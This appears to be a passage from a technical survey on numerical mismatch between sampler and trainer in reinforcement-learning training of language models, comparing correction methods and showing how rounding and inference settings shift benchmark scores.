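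The claims about FP16 are harder to reconcile. Qi and colleagues report that it virtually eliminates the mismatch and stabilizes training, but Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed. Both results can be correct, since the two groups used different models and problems, but in that case FP16 does not reliably prevent collapse. Either the small remaining mismatch was enough to make Zhang and colleagues' run collapse, or the run failed for another reason. Repeating it with a sampler like VeXact, which makes the gap exactly zero, would help to decide. If the run still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the cause.

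BF16 makes the discrepancy larger, and Zhong and colleagues showed that a discrepancy can cause collapse without any policy lag. Both claims are compatible with Li and colleagues' evidence that policy lag amplifies itself. The learning rate can matter too. If training moves the weights to where rounding does more damage, then either removing the rounding differences or lowering the learning rate to slow the movement could prevent a collapse.

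### Repeating a published result on another engine

A published RL result depends partly on the software used to produce it. Qi and colleagues ran the same BF16 algorithm in two frameworks, where it peaked at 73 percent in verl and 84 percent in Oat before declining. They attribute such differences to the training engines, PyTorch FSDP in verl and DeepSpeed in Oat, although some of the 11-point gap could be variation between runs. An algorithm that is stable on one engine may therefore collapse on another, and a failed replication does not prove that the original result was wrong.

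Before trying to replicate a run, researchers can measure the numerical discrepancy on their own system by generating a few hundred responses with the sampler and recomputing the token probabilities in the trainer with the same weights. They should check the largest gaps as well as the average, and measure again later in training because the discrepancy may grow. For a mixture-of-experts model, they should also check how often the sampler and trainer choose the same experts. They can compare these figures with the original run only if the original paper reports them too.

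The measurement should separate numerical discrepancy, which comes from differences in precision or software, from policy lag, which comes from the sampler using older weights than the trainer. The verl documentation also treats these as distinct problems. A second team that uses the same engine and number format but lets the sampler fall four versions behind might see a collapse that the original team did not. Published settings should therefore include how often the sampler receives new weights, how many updates the trainer makes per batch, and whether the old probabilities come from the sampler or the trainer.

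A repeat also has to run long enough to show a collapse. Zhong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts run began to decline only after step 280, and their GRPO run partly recovered before its final collapse more than 900 steps later. A repeat that stops after 200 steps might match the published curve and still miss the failure. If a longer run does collapse, repeating part of it with an exactly matched sampler can show whether numerical discrepancy caused it. This is easier for small models trained with FSDP, which VeXact supports, than for large systems that split a model across many GPUs differently for sampling and training.

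## Corrections for the disagreement between sampler and trainer

To correct for the disagreement between sampler and trainer, developers can reweight the sampled tokens when computing the gradient, bring the two programs' probabilities closer together, or make them identical. Making them identical removes the numerical discrepancy but can slow training severely, and several of the faster remedies have failed in some runs. Nearly all the tests of these remedies measured maths or puzzle scores, not refusals.

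### Importance weights

If the sampler draws a token less often than the trainer's probabilities imply, the trainer can compensate by giving that token more weight in the gradient. The importance weight is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, either for one token or for a whole response:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t$$

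Multiplying a response's gradient by $W$ removes the bias exactly. Multiplying each token's contribution by $w_t$ removes only part of it, because $w_t$ corrects for the difference between sampler and trainer in the probability of that token, but not in the probability of the text before it.

Exact weights can make the gradient very noisy, because a few of them are very large. Yu and colleagues found that, in a mixture-of-experts model after RL, exact token weights raised an upper bound on the gradient's noise more than twentyfold. Developers therefore set a threshold $C$, such as 2 or 3. Truncation lowers any larger weight to $C$, and masking replaces it with zero.

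Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the trainer gives it 40 percent, so $w_t = 4$. The weights of the other tokens in the response multiply to 0.4, so $W = 1.6$. With $C = 2$, the rules give this token the following weights:

| Rule | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level truncation | $\min(w_t, C)$ | 2 |
| Token-level masking | $w_t$ if $w_t \le C$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
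| Sequence-level truncation | $\min(W, C)$ | 1.6 |
| Sequence-level masking | $W$ if $W \le C$, otherwise 0 | 1.6 |

If the other weights multiplied to 1 instead, $W$ would be 4. Sequence-level truncation would then give every token in the response a weight of 2, and sequence-level masking would discard the whole response. A variant of token-level masking called IcePop also drops tokens whose weight is too small.

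Qi and colleagues compared several of these rules on their 1,460 solvable maths problems, with a threshold of 3 and four updates per batch:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level truncation | BF16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | collapsed later |
| GRPO with sequence-level masking | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
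| Policy gradient with exact sequence weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

Adding these corrections to GRPO requires an extra forward pass, which adds an estimated 25 percent to training compute. The plain policy gradient avoids this pass by dividing the trainer's current probability by the one the sampler recorded.

The ranking was different when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in BF16 with a threshold of 2 and one update per batch. Only token-level truncation prevented a collapse. Most of the other weighting rules delayed the collapse, but those runs then collapsed more completely than the uncorrected run. The two set-ups differ in so many ways that neither ranking is a safe guide for a new model.

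Zhong and colleagues could judge corrections more directly because their VeXact sampler matches the trainer exactly. They truncated token weights and rejected any response whose accumulated gap was too large. With both measures, training with vLLM closely followed training with VeXact. Rejection worked better when based only on the gap at identical weights than when it also counted how far the policy had moved since sampling. But without an exact reference, developers have to find the thresholds largely by trial and error, and rejection may discard responses the model could have learned from.

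### A cap that depends on the token's probability

Because the same numerical disagreement changes the importance weight most when the model is unsure, a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. Calibrated importance sampling, which Yu and colleagues propose, lowers the cap as the trainer's probability $p$ rises:

$$f_t = \min\big(w_t,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

They used $\lambda = 2.3$. For the token in the example, the cap is 1 + 2.3 × 0.6 = 2.38, so its weight falls from 4 to 2.38. A second token, with a probability of 60 percent in the sampler and 95 percent in the trainer, has a weight of only 1.58, which a fixed cap of 2 would leave unchanged. But the two programs' odds for this token differ by a factor of 12.7, compared with 6 for the first token. The calibrated cap reduces its weight to 1.115. In both cases, the cap allows the odds to differ by a factor of at most 3.3.

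When $p$ is very close to 1, the cap is so tight that it cuts off ordinary rounding error in the stored probabilities. The method therefore uses 0.005 in the formula whenever $1-p$ is smaller than that. Removing this floor lowered average accuracy for the smallest model in the table from 34.8 to 29.0 percent.

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths and tested them on five maths benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

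| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Token-level truncation | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop masking | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average for every model, but it led the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is about as much as scores varied between seeds. The uncorrected runs did not collapse either, so the comparison shows little about whether the method prevents collapse.

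The tests on the smallest model are stronger evidence for a cap that varies with probability. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, but accuracy fell to 8.9 percent. Raising very small weights as well as capping large ones lowered accuracy to 6.0 percent. Small weights add almost no noise, so there is little reason to change them.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a correction from the gradient instead of multiplying by a weight. The correction removes the drift, the part of the update that pulls the trainer towards the sampler or pushes it away regardless of which tokens led to success. For each token, they replace the direction $s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ with

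$$\tilde{s}_t = s_t - \sum_v \mu_v s_v$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\mu_v$ is the sampler's probability for token $v$. In the earlier example with two equally good tokens, samples of A and B contributed +0.5 and −0.5, but the sampler drew A 55 percent of the time, so the average was 0.05 instead of zero. Subtracting 0.05 from both changes the contributions to +0.45 and −0.55, and their average is now 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.

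*Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that a trainer can get the same result by using the sampler's logits in the forward pass. Let $e_y$ be a list with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the trainer's logits is $e_y - \pi$, and its average under the sampler is $\mu - \pi$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(e_y - \pi) - (\mu - \pi) = e_y - \mu$$

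which is the gradient the trainer would compute if its probabilities were the sampler's.

Storing the sampler's probabilities for the full vocabulary would take too much memory. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each would need 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer's distribution. In their tests, storing either 128 or 32 tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary.

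The added time depends on the sampler. Marek and Ryabinin's own sampler added less than 1 percent to training time. When Li and colleagues used vLLM, recording the top 128 tokens increased generation time from 6.5 to 14.7 seconds per step. A full step took 62 seconds, compared with 50 for ordinary on-policy training.

Score centering helped most when the sampler was heavily quantized. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on maths with three versions of the sampler. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy. When they also reduced the KV cache to 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncated weights 51. With 8-bit integers in the sampler and 4-bit integers in the cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated weights 12, and every other method less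 than 5.

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made these conditions severe because they lacked the resources for long runs with a small mismatch, so they used short runs with a large one instead. They argue that drift builds up with every step, so a small mismatch should do similar damage more slowly. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it directly.

### Correcting for an outdated sampler

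Score centering removes the drift, but the trainer still learns from tokens drawn from the sampler's distribution rather than its own. This matters little if the two distributions stay close, but with an outdated sampler they move further apart at every step. Marek and Ryabinin reported in September 2026 that score centering alone was best for a quantized sampler, but that an outdated one also needed importance weights. Li and colleagues reproduced this contrast in October on number puzzles, and their results after 40 steps are below. The outdated samplers kept their original model weights throughout, except under the discrepancy-lag correction, which can send them new ones.

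| Correction | 0.6B, FP8 sampler | 0.6B, outdated sampler | 1.7B, outdated sampler | 8B, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 8.2% | 8.2% | 33.4% | 35.4% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 51.4% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% | not tested | 51.8% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | not tested | 31.7% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
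| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% | 57.6% | 55.3% |

Score centering matched on-policy training with the FP8 sampler. With an outdated sampler, the 0.6-billion-parameter model learned little and the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up worse than before training. The 8-billion-parameter model, however, was about as accurate with score centering as with the other corrections in the table, even though score centering moved its output distribution much further from that of on-policy training than they did. That comparison used only one run per method, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally less sensitive.

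Li and colleagues' discrepancy-lag correction treats numerical discrepancy and policy lag separately, after splitting them with the extra forward pass at the sampler's old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The lag ratio is then

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}$$

and the update is

$$\hat{g} = \sum_t A_t\,\big(m_t\,\rho_t\,s_t - C_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, and $m_t$ is 1 if the lag ratio is within a set range and 0 otherwise. $C_t$ is the sampler's average of $m_t\rho_t s_t$ over the possible next tokens, so subtracting it removes the drift, as in score centering.

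In the previous section's example, the token's probability in the trainer rose from 48 percent with the old weights to 60 percent with the current ones, so its lag ratio is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25. If the advantage is positive, the ratio exceeds the limit of 1.2, so $m_t$ is 0 and the token contributes only through $C_t$. If the advantage is negative, the allowed range is 0.8 to 3, so the token keeps its weight of 1.25.

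The method also sends new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. The effective sample size shows how much of a batch still contributes useful information after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_t^2]}$$

The effective sample size is 1 if every ratio is 1. If 90 percent of tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and 10 percent have a ratio of 5.5, the average ratio is still 1, but the effective sample size is only 0.31. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with importance weights began to go wrong at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below 0.5. Each run with the discrepancy-lag correction needed to update the sampler only once in 40 steps.

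The correction is slow. Each step took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for importance weights, although a redundant calculation accounted for about 19 of the 113 seconds. Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic set-up, in which the sampler received new model weights after every step and its tokens were about three versions old on average. Their correction reached 55.9 percent accuracy. Importance weights reached 52.9 percent and took a little over half as long per step. Each method was run only once, so the three-point gap may be due to chance, and importance weights, the simpler method, are a reasonable first choice when the lag is short.

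### Using FP16 in both programs

Switching both the sampler and the trainer from BF16 to FP16 makes their probabilities more similar, whereas reweighting leaves those probabilities unchanged. Qi and colleagues measured a gap about 24 times smaller for whole responses with FP16. In their main test, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered after the switch, and even the policy gradient with exact sequence weights, which is normally too noisy to be practical, trained well.

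In tests of different format combinations for the sampler and trainer, training with a BF16 trainer remained stable for longer as the sampler's precision increased. With FP32 sampling, it was fully stable but slow. FP16 in both programs gave the smallest gap without any loss of speed. The benefit extended to other models and training methods. In BF16, a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama became unstable after about 150 steps, and a run with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, collapsed after about 600. Both were stable in FP16.

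FP16's narrow range means that gradients need loss scaling, so all the GPUs have to check for overflow together before each update. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be difficult for extremely large models, though they expect engineers to solve it.

The benefit of FP16 also varies between experiments. Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed much like their BF16 run. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, possibly because their uncorrected runs were already stable. Both results are reasons to test FP16 on a given system before relying on it.

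### Matching the most sensitive parts

In mixture-of-experts models, higher precision makes the sampler and trainer less likely to choose different experts, but they still can. Router replay prevents this by recording the sampler's choices and making the trainer use them. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B uses four experts in each of 24 layers, so router replay records 96 choices per token, or nearly a million for a response of 10,000 tokens. Ordinary rounding differences remain even when every expert matches. Marek and Ryabinin did not use router replay in their 30-billion-parameter experiments but recommend it in practice.

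Another partial remedy is to use FP32 for the output head, the last layer, which produces the logits. This avoids rounding the logits to BF16 but cannot undo differences from earlier layers. Qi and colleagues report that an FP32 head did not prevent collapse in earlier experiments.

Many developers want to run the sampler in FP8 because generating responses takes so much computation. If only the sampler uses FP8, the two programs work with different weights. For example, a weight of 1.06 rounds to 1.0625 in BF16 but to 1 in E4M3, an FP8 format, ignoring scales. If the trainer also uses FP8 in its forward pass, both programs use 1. Marek and Ryabinin recommend matching the formats like this, although they did not do so in their own tests. Different kernels can still produce different rounding errors, and the trainer computes its gradient from a coarser model.

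The evidence on how much an unmatched FP8 sampler harms training is mixed. It lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model by about 20 points, but Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter model trained stably with an unmatched FP8 sampler. Marek and Ryabinin also cite *FP8-RL* (2026), in which FP8 sampling was stable with token-level weights alone. However, they note that Microsoft AI had runs diverge with BF16 sampling, even though it had tried to minimize the mismatch. The sampler's number format alone is therefore not enough to predict whether training will be stable.

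### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate during training because the mismatch in their experiments stayed small when updates were smaller. A low rate from the start would also prevent collapse, but it would slow down early training, which is still healthy. They therefore time the decay by the sudden increase in response length. If the increase comes at step N, the learning rate stays constant until about step 1.8N, then halves about every 1.8N steps until it reaches a tenth of its original value.

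The factor of 1.8 comes from experiments on two models. Qwen3-4B-Base's responses became much longer around step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the increase came around step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. Two models are not enough to establish a general rule, and the signal is useless if responses never suddenly become longer.

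The schedule also stabilized the FP16 run and a run with token-level masking, both of which otherwise collapsed. It further improved test accuracy in a run with token-level truncation, which was already stable. This suggests that lowering the learning rate complements the other corrections, although it may also prevent collapses that rounding did not cause.

### Making the probabilities identical

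If the sampler and trainer compute exactly the same probabilities from the same weights, there is no numerical discrepancy to correct. Thinking Machines tested this in 2025 using its batch-invariant kernels. An RL run without correction collapsed near step 318. When the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit, the KL divergence between them stayed at zero and training did not collapse.

Batch invariance removes the disagreement only if the sampler and trainer also run the same operations in the same way. For vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (November 2025), the vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every kernel in the forward pass of both programs. They used vLLM's forward kernels in the trainer and wrote matching backward passes, which inference software does not need. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on school maths, the matched run reached a higher reward within 100 steps than an unmatched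 run, but was 2.4 times slower. The two programs still had separate copies of the model's code, so a small change to one could break the match.

The sampler and trainer are harder to match for larger models because developers split these models across GPUs, often differently for sampling and training. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) reports that enforcing one order of addition reduces training throughput by up to 91 percent, which would make a run about 11 times as long. That figure includes the slowdown from turning off ways of splitting the model that the method does not support.

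In mixture-of-experts models, some of this overhead comes from communication between GPUs. A token's experts may be on several GPUs, and a fast system has each GPU add up the outputs of its own experts and send only the total. vLLM's bitwise-consistent recipes for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.1 instead return every expert's output separately to the token's original GPU, which adds them in a fixed order. This keeps the results bitwise identical but sends more data between GPUs.

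*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels. For generation, it uses two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. This result is compatible with the 91 percent figure because it concerns kernels that DeepSeek designed for its own model, whereas the 91 percent is a worst case for a whole training system.

Zhong and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of matched and unmatched training among these experiments, using Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 GPUs with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.1 recipes show that exact matching is possible for larger models, but not how much it improves their training.

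Even an exact numerical match between sampler and trainer leaves policy lag if the sampler holds older weights. Nor does a match close the deployment gap unless the finished model runs on the same serving stack as the sampler. For example, releasing a 4-bit version after training with matched BF16 programs changes the model again.

### What laboratories report using in 2026

Laboratories have published different approaches. DeepSeek uses bitwise-matched kernels across pretraining, post-training and inference, and says they also help with debugging because engineers can reproduce a loss spike exactly. The Ling team uses masking. According to Yu and colleagues, the team introduced IcePop in 2025 and has since reported KPop, which masks a token when the KL divergence between its sampler and trainer probabilities is too large.

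*s$^3$* (2026), a November report on training groups of cooperating agents, uses FP8 weights and an FP8 cache for part of its sampling, while the trainer runs in BF16 with FP32 master weights. It discards responses more than four updates old, masks extreme tokens with IcePop, and uses score centering to remove the drift that masking brings back. This combination fits Marek and Ryabinin's advice to add importance weights to score centering when the sampler may be outdated. The run did not test each remedy separately, so it does not show which were necessary.

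### What to log during training

Because no correction is reliable in every setting, developers need measurements that show when one is failing. The sampler should record the probability it actually used for each token and the version of the weights that produced it. From these records and a forward pass at the sampler's weights, the trainer can calculate most of the following:

| Measurement | What it helps to detect |
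|---|---|
| Average and largest per-token gap | Rare but severe disagreements that the average hides |
| Numerical discrepancy and policy lag, separately | Whether to change the arithmetic or update the sampler more often |
| Effective sample size | A few tokens dominating the update |
| Share of tokens truncated or masked, and of responses rejected | A correction that is discarding too much data |
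| Average response length and size of the gradient | Growing instability from any cause |
| Share of layers with the same experts | Routing differences in mixture-of-experts models |

An increase in the maximum gap over time is more informative than a single high value, because Zhong and colleagues found gaps close to 1 in ordinary training with vLLM. The threshold of one half for the effective sample size comes from small models trained for 40 steps and may need adjusting for other models.

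Totals for whole responses, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, can also mislead. Positive and negative gaps can cancel, and a consistent per-token gap gives a larger total for longer responses. Logging the per-token gap as well helps to distinguish growing disagreement from longer responses.

Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests should also record which responses the correction discards. Differences between the sampler and trainer accumulate with length, so a rule that rejects whole responses is likely to discard long ones more often than short ones. Refusals are often short, so the remaining batch could contain a higher share of refusals than the sampler produced, which might change what the model learns. None of the experiments described above measured this effect.

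## How small numerical differences move benchmark scores

Rounding can change a model's benchmark score even when its weights stay fixed. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the same 30 competition maths problems six times with greedy decoding, changing only the batch size and the number of GPUs. The model solved between 11 and 16 problems per run in BF16 and 13 in every FP32 run.

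### From a near-tie to a different answer

Yuan and colleagues recorded the token probabilities at the point where two BF16 answers to the same question diverged. In the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, both had about 46.6 percent, but "have" was higher by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the model chose it and continued from a different text. In the first answer, the gap between the two logits was $\ln(49.75/43.91) \approx 0.125$, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step could therefore have made the two probabilities nearly equal.

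The amount of rounding error that builds up inside the model is a poor predictor of where a change in precision will change the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave to 100 school maths questions in BF16 and FP16. The error before the output layer was about the same whether or not the texts diverged. But the median gap between the two leading logits was about 0.00001 where texts diverged and 5.9 in texts that stayed the same. In 30 of the 59 diverging texts, the two logits were exactly tied.

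Longer responses contain more near-ties. Let $g$ be the gap between the two leading logits and $\Delta$ the amount by which another GPU model changes it. The leading token changes only if $\Delta$ is larger than $g$ and has the right sign, which happens about half the time. For a response of $L$ tokens,

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(g < |\Delta|), \qquad P(\text{text changes}) \approx 1-(1-p)^L$$

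*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* measured both quantities for three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. About 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1, and switching GPU models typically changed the gap by 0.063 in BF16. That makes $p$ about 0.003, so roughly a quarter of 100-token responses and 95 percent of 1,000-token responses would change. With FP32 arithmetic, the gap typically changed by less than 0.00004, and only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of 1,000-token responses would change. The formula's predictions were typically 1.5 times the measured rates. The formula also implies that ten times less noise gives ten times fewer changes, so only exact numerical agreement would eliminate them.

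Small numerical differences often change a model's text without changing the result. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts to a server under load without batch-invariant kernels. The text varied for 58 prompts, but the final label varied for only 5. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in BF16 and FP16, only 26 percent of the programs were identical, but 98 percent gave the same test result.

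Answers that require long calculations change between runs more often than short labels do. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), answers to up to 9.8 percent of GSM8K questions switched between right and wrong from one run to another, compared with at most 1.5 percent of items in two classification tasks. Part of the reason may be that near-ties often involve numbers. Du and colleagues found that digits appeared among the changed tokens eight times as often as their overall frequency would suggest.

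### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH500 (500 maths problems) and three sets of programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. They ran each benchmark in 12 configurations, combining two GPU models (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores under greedy decoding, in percentage points.

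| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| AIME, FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
| AIME, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

On the programming tasks, the standard deviation was 0.4 to 2.3 points in BF16 and at most 0.8 in FP32. FP16 usually came in between, but for the two reasoning models it was sometimes no better than BF16.

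The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's summary is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst scores was wider. The six A100 scores alone ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent.

Response length also varied. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the standard deviation of the number of tokens per answer to a given problem averaged about 9,200 in BF16, 6,000 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For the two instruction-tuned models, it was about 210 or less, partly because Yuan and colleagues limited those models to 2,048 tokens per answer and the reasoning models to 32,768. Greedy decoding can also make the DeepSeek model get stuck repeating text, so some of its answers may have reached the limit in one configuration and finished normally in another.

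Token probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, and slightly more with small batches than with large ones, but accuracy scores showed no clear pattern across configurations. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a BF16 score by adding a fixed amount for the hardware.

### FP32 arithmetic with 16-bit storage

Running everything in FP32 doubles memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16. It converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before multiplying, and does the multiplication in FP32. This cannot recover digits lost when the weights were stored in BF16, but it makes the rounding errors during the calculation much smaller.

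LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and was almost as repeatable. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3 percent on AIME in all six A100 configurations, the same as in FP32. Its MATH500 scores stayed between 86.6 and 86.8 percent, while in BF16 they ranged from 85.4 to 88.6.

LayerCast saves memory without a matching gain in speed, because it writes out an FP32 copy of each layer's weights and the GPU then has to read that larger copy for every new token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* proposes ReproFuse, which converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel instead and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. ReproFuse also fixes the order of addition, so its linear layers give identical bits on three NVIDIA GPU models. Across those GPUs, 31 to 100 percent of problems produced different texts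 in BF16, compared with at most 0.51 percent with LayerCast and at most 0.08 percent with ReproFuse.

Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation. It recomputes only the output layer in FP32, and only when the two highest logits differ by less than 0.001. For TinyLlama, it raised the share of answers that were identical in BF16 and FP16 from 41 to 63 percent and added less than 4 percent to response time. It had no benefit with batches of eight or more, so it is unsuitable for most large evaluations.

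### How precise a test score can be

A model's score can vary less on a longer test even when more of its answers change, because each problem is worth fewer points. On AIME 2024, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so one model's standard deviation of 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, one problem is worth 0.2 points, so the same model's standard deviation of 1.04 points is about five problems.

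The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test with other questions of the same kind. For $n$ questions, one answer each, and a true success rate $p$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 9.1 points for 30 questions, 2.2 for 500 and 1.4 for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The same formula applies to refusal rates. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, the standard error is 3 points.

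Sampling several answers to each question reduces only part of this error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance into data variance, which arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance, which arises because the model can answer the same question differently. With $K$ answers per question,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{prediction}}/K}{n}}$$

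Suppose a model solves half the questions 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Then $V_{\text{data}}$ is 0.16 and $V_{\text{prediction}}$ is 0.09. The table shows the resulting errors in points. The last two columns leave out $V_{\text{data}}$ because repeating a test does not change its questions.

| Answers per question | New questions, 30 | New questions, 500 | Same 30 questions | Same 500 questions |
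|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sampling 64 answers per question instead of one makes the score on those same questions eight times as precise, but it hardly improves a 30-question test as a measure of general maths ability. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found the same limit on a coding benchmark, where differences between tasks accounted for 59 to 95 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error by only 23 percent at the low end of that range and 3 percent at the high end.

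In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy AIME scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the six A100 configurations and 11.8 across the six L40S ones. Six scores give only a rough estimate, but both figures are at least as large as you would expect if the model had drawn a new random answer to every problem. Greedy decoding therefore gave little or no protection against run-to-run variation for long BF16 responses.

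### Random scatter and systematic change

Rounding usually makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K questions in BF16 and FP16, and it answered 9 correctly only in BF16 and 10 correctly only in FP16. The share of questions whose result changed in either direction, called churn, was therefore 19 percent, while the net change in the score, or shift, was one point, from 27 percent in BF16 to 28 percent in FP16. Nineteen changes in random directions typically leave a net difference of about $\sqrt{19}$, or four questions, so a shift of one is no evidence that FP16 is better. Churn depends on the model and prompt. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 percent of the questions, had a churn of only 2 percent.

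Even a larger shift in score may be due to chance. When Verma switched Qwen3-8B from one attention library to another, the text changed on 55 percent of 256 GSM8K questions and the score rose from 90.2 to 92.6 percent. Repeated runs with one library changed fewer than 1 percent of texts, so the switch caused the differences in text. But the gain was only six questions, too few to show that the second library gives better answers.

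A systematic change shifts scores the same way in every run, so averaging over runs does not remove the shift. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five inference engines and a reference library, all in FP16 with greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest spread was 16.6 points, on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 percent with the reference library and 61.9 percent with Ollama.

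Most of that gap came from prompt and sampling settings, not rounding. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and applied a penalty for repeating tokens, which hurts a model that has to repeat numbers as it reasons. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. After Pape and colleagues aligned such settings, smaller numerical effects remained, but none consistently raised or lowered scores. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses stored computations for text that several prompts share, raised the same model's score on the 198-question science test GPQA by 3.5 points (seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (one question) in another engine.

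Differences in the prompt can also look like hardware noise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, the date change alone caused as many as 37.6 percent of problems to appear to diverge between GPUs. Evaluators should therefore compare the exact input tokens before attributing a divergence to arithmetic.

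### When sampling noise hides rounding noise

At temperatures above zero, the typical BF16 change of 0.063 in the logit gap between two equally likely tokens moves their probabilities by only about 1.6 percentage points. Individual answers may change, but the average score should stay nearly the same unless rounding errors consistently make right answers more or less likely.

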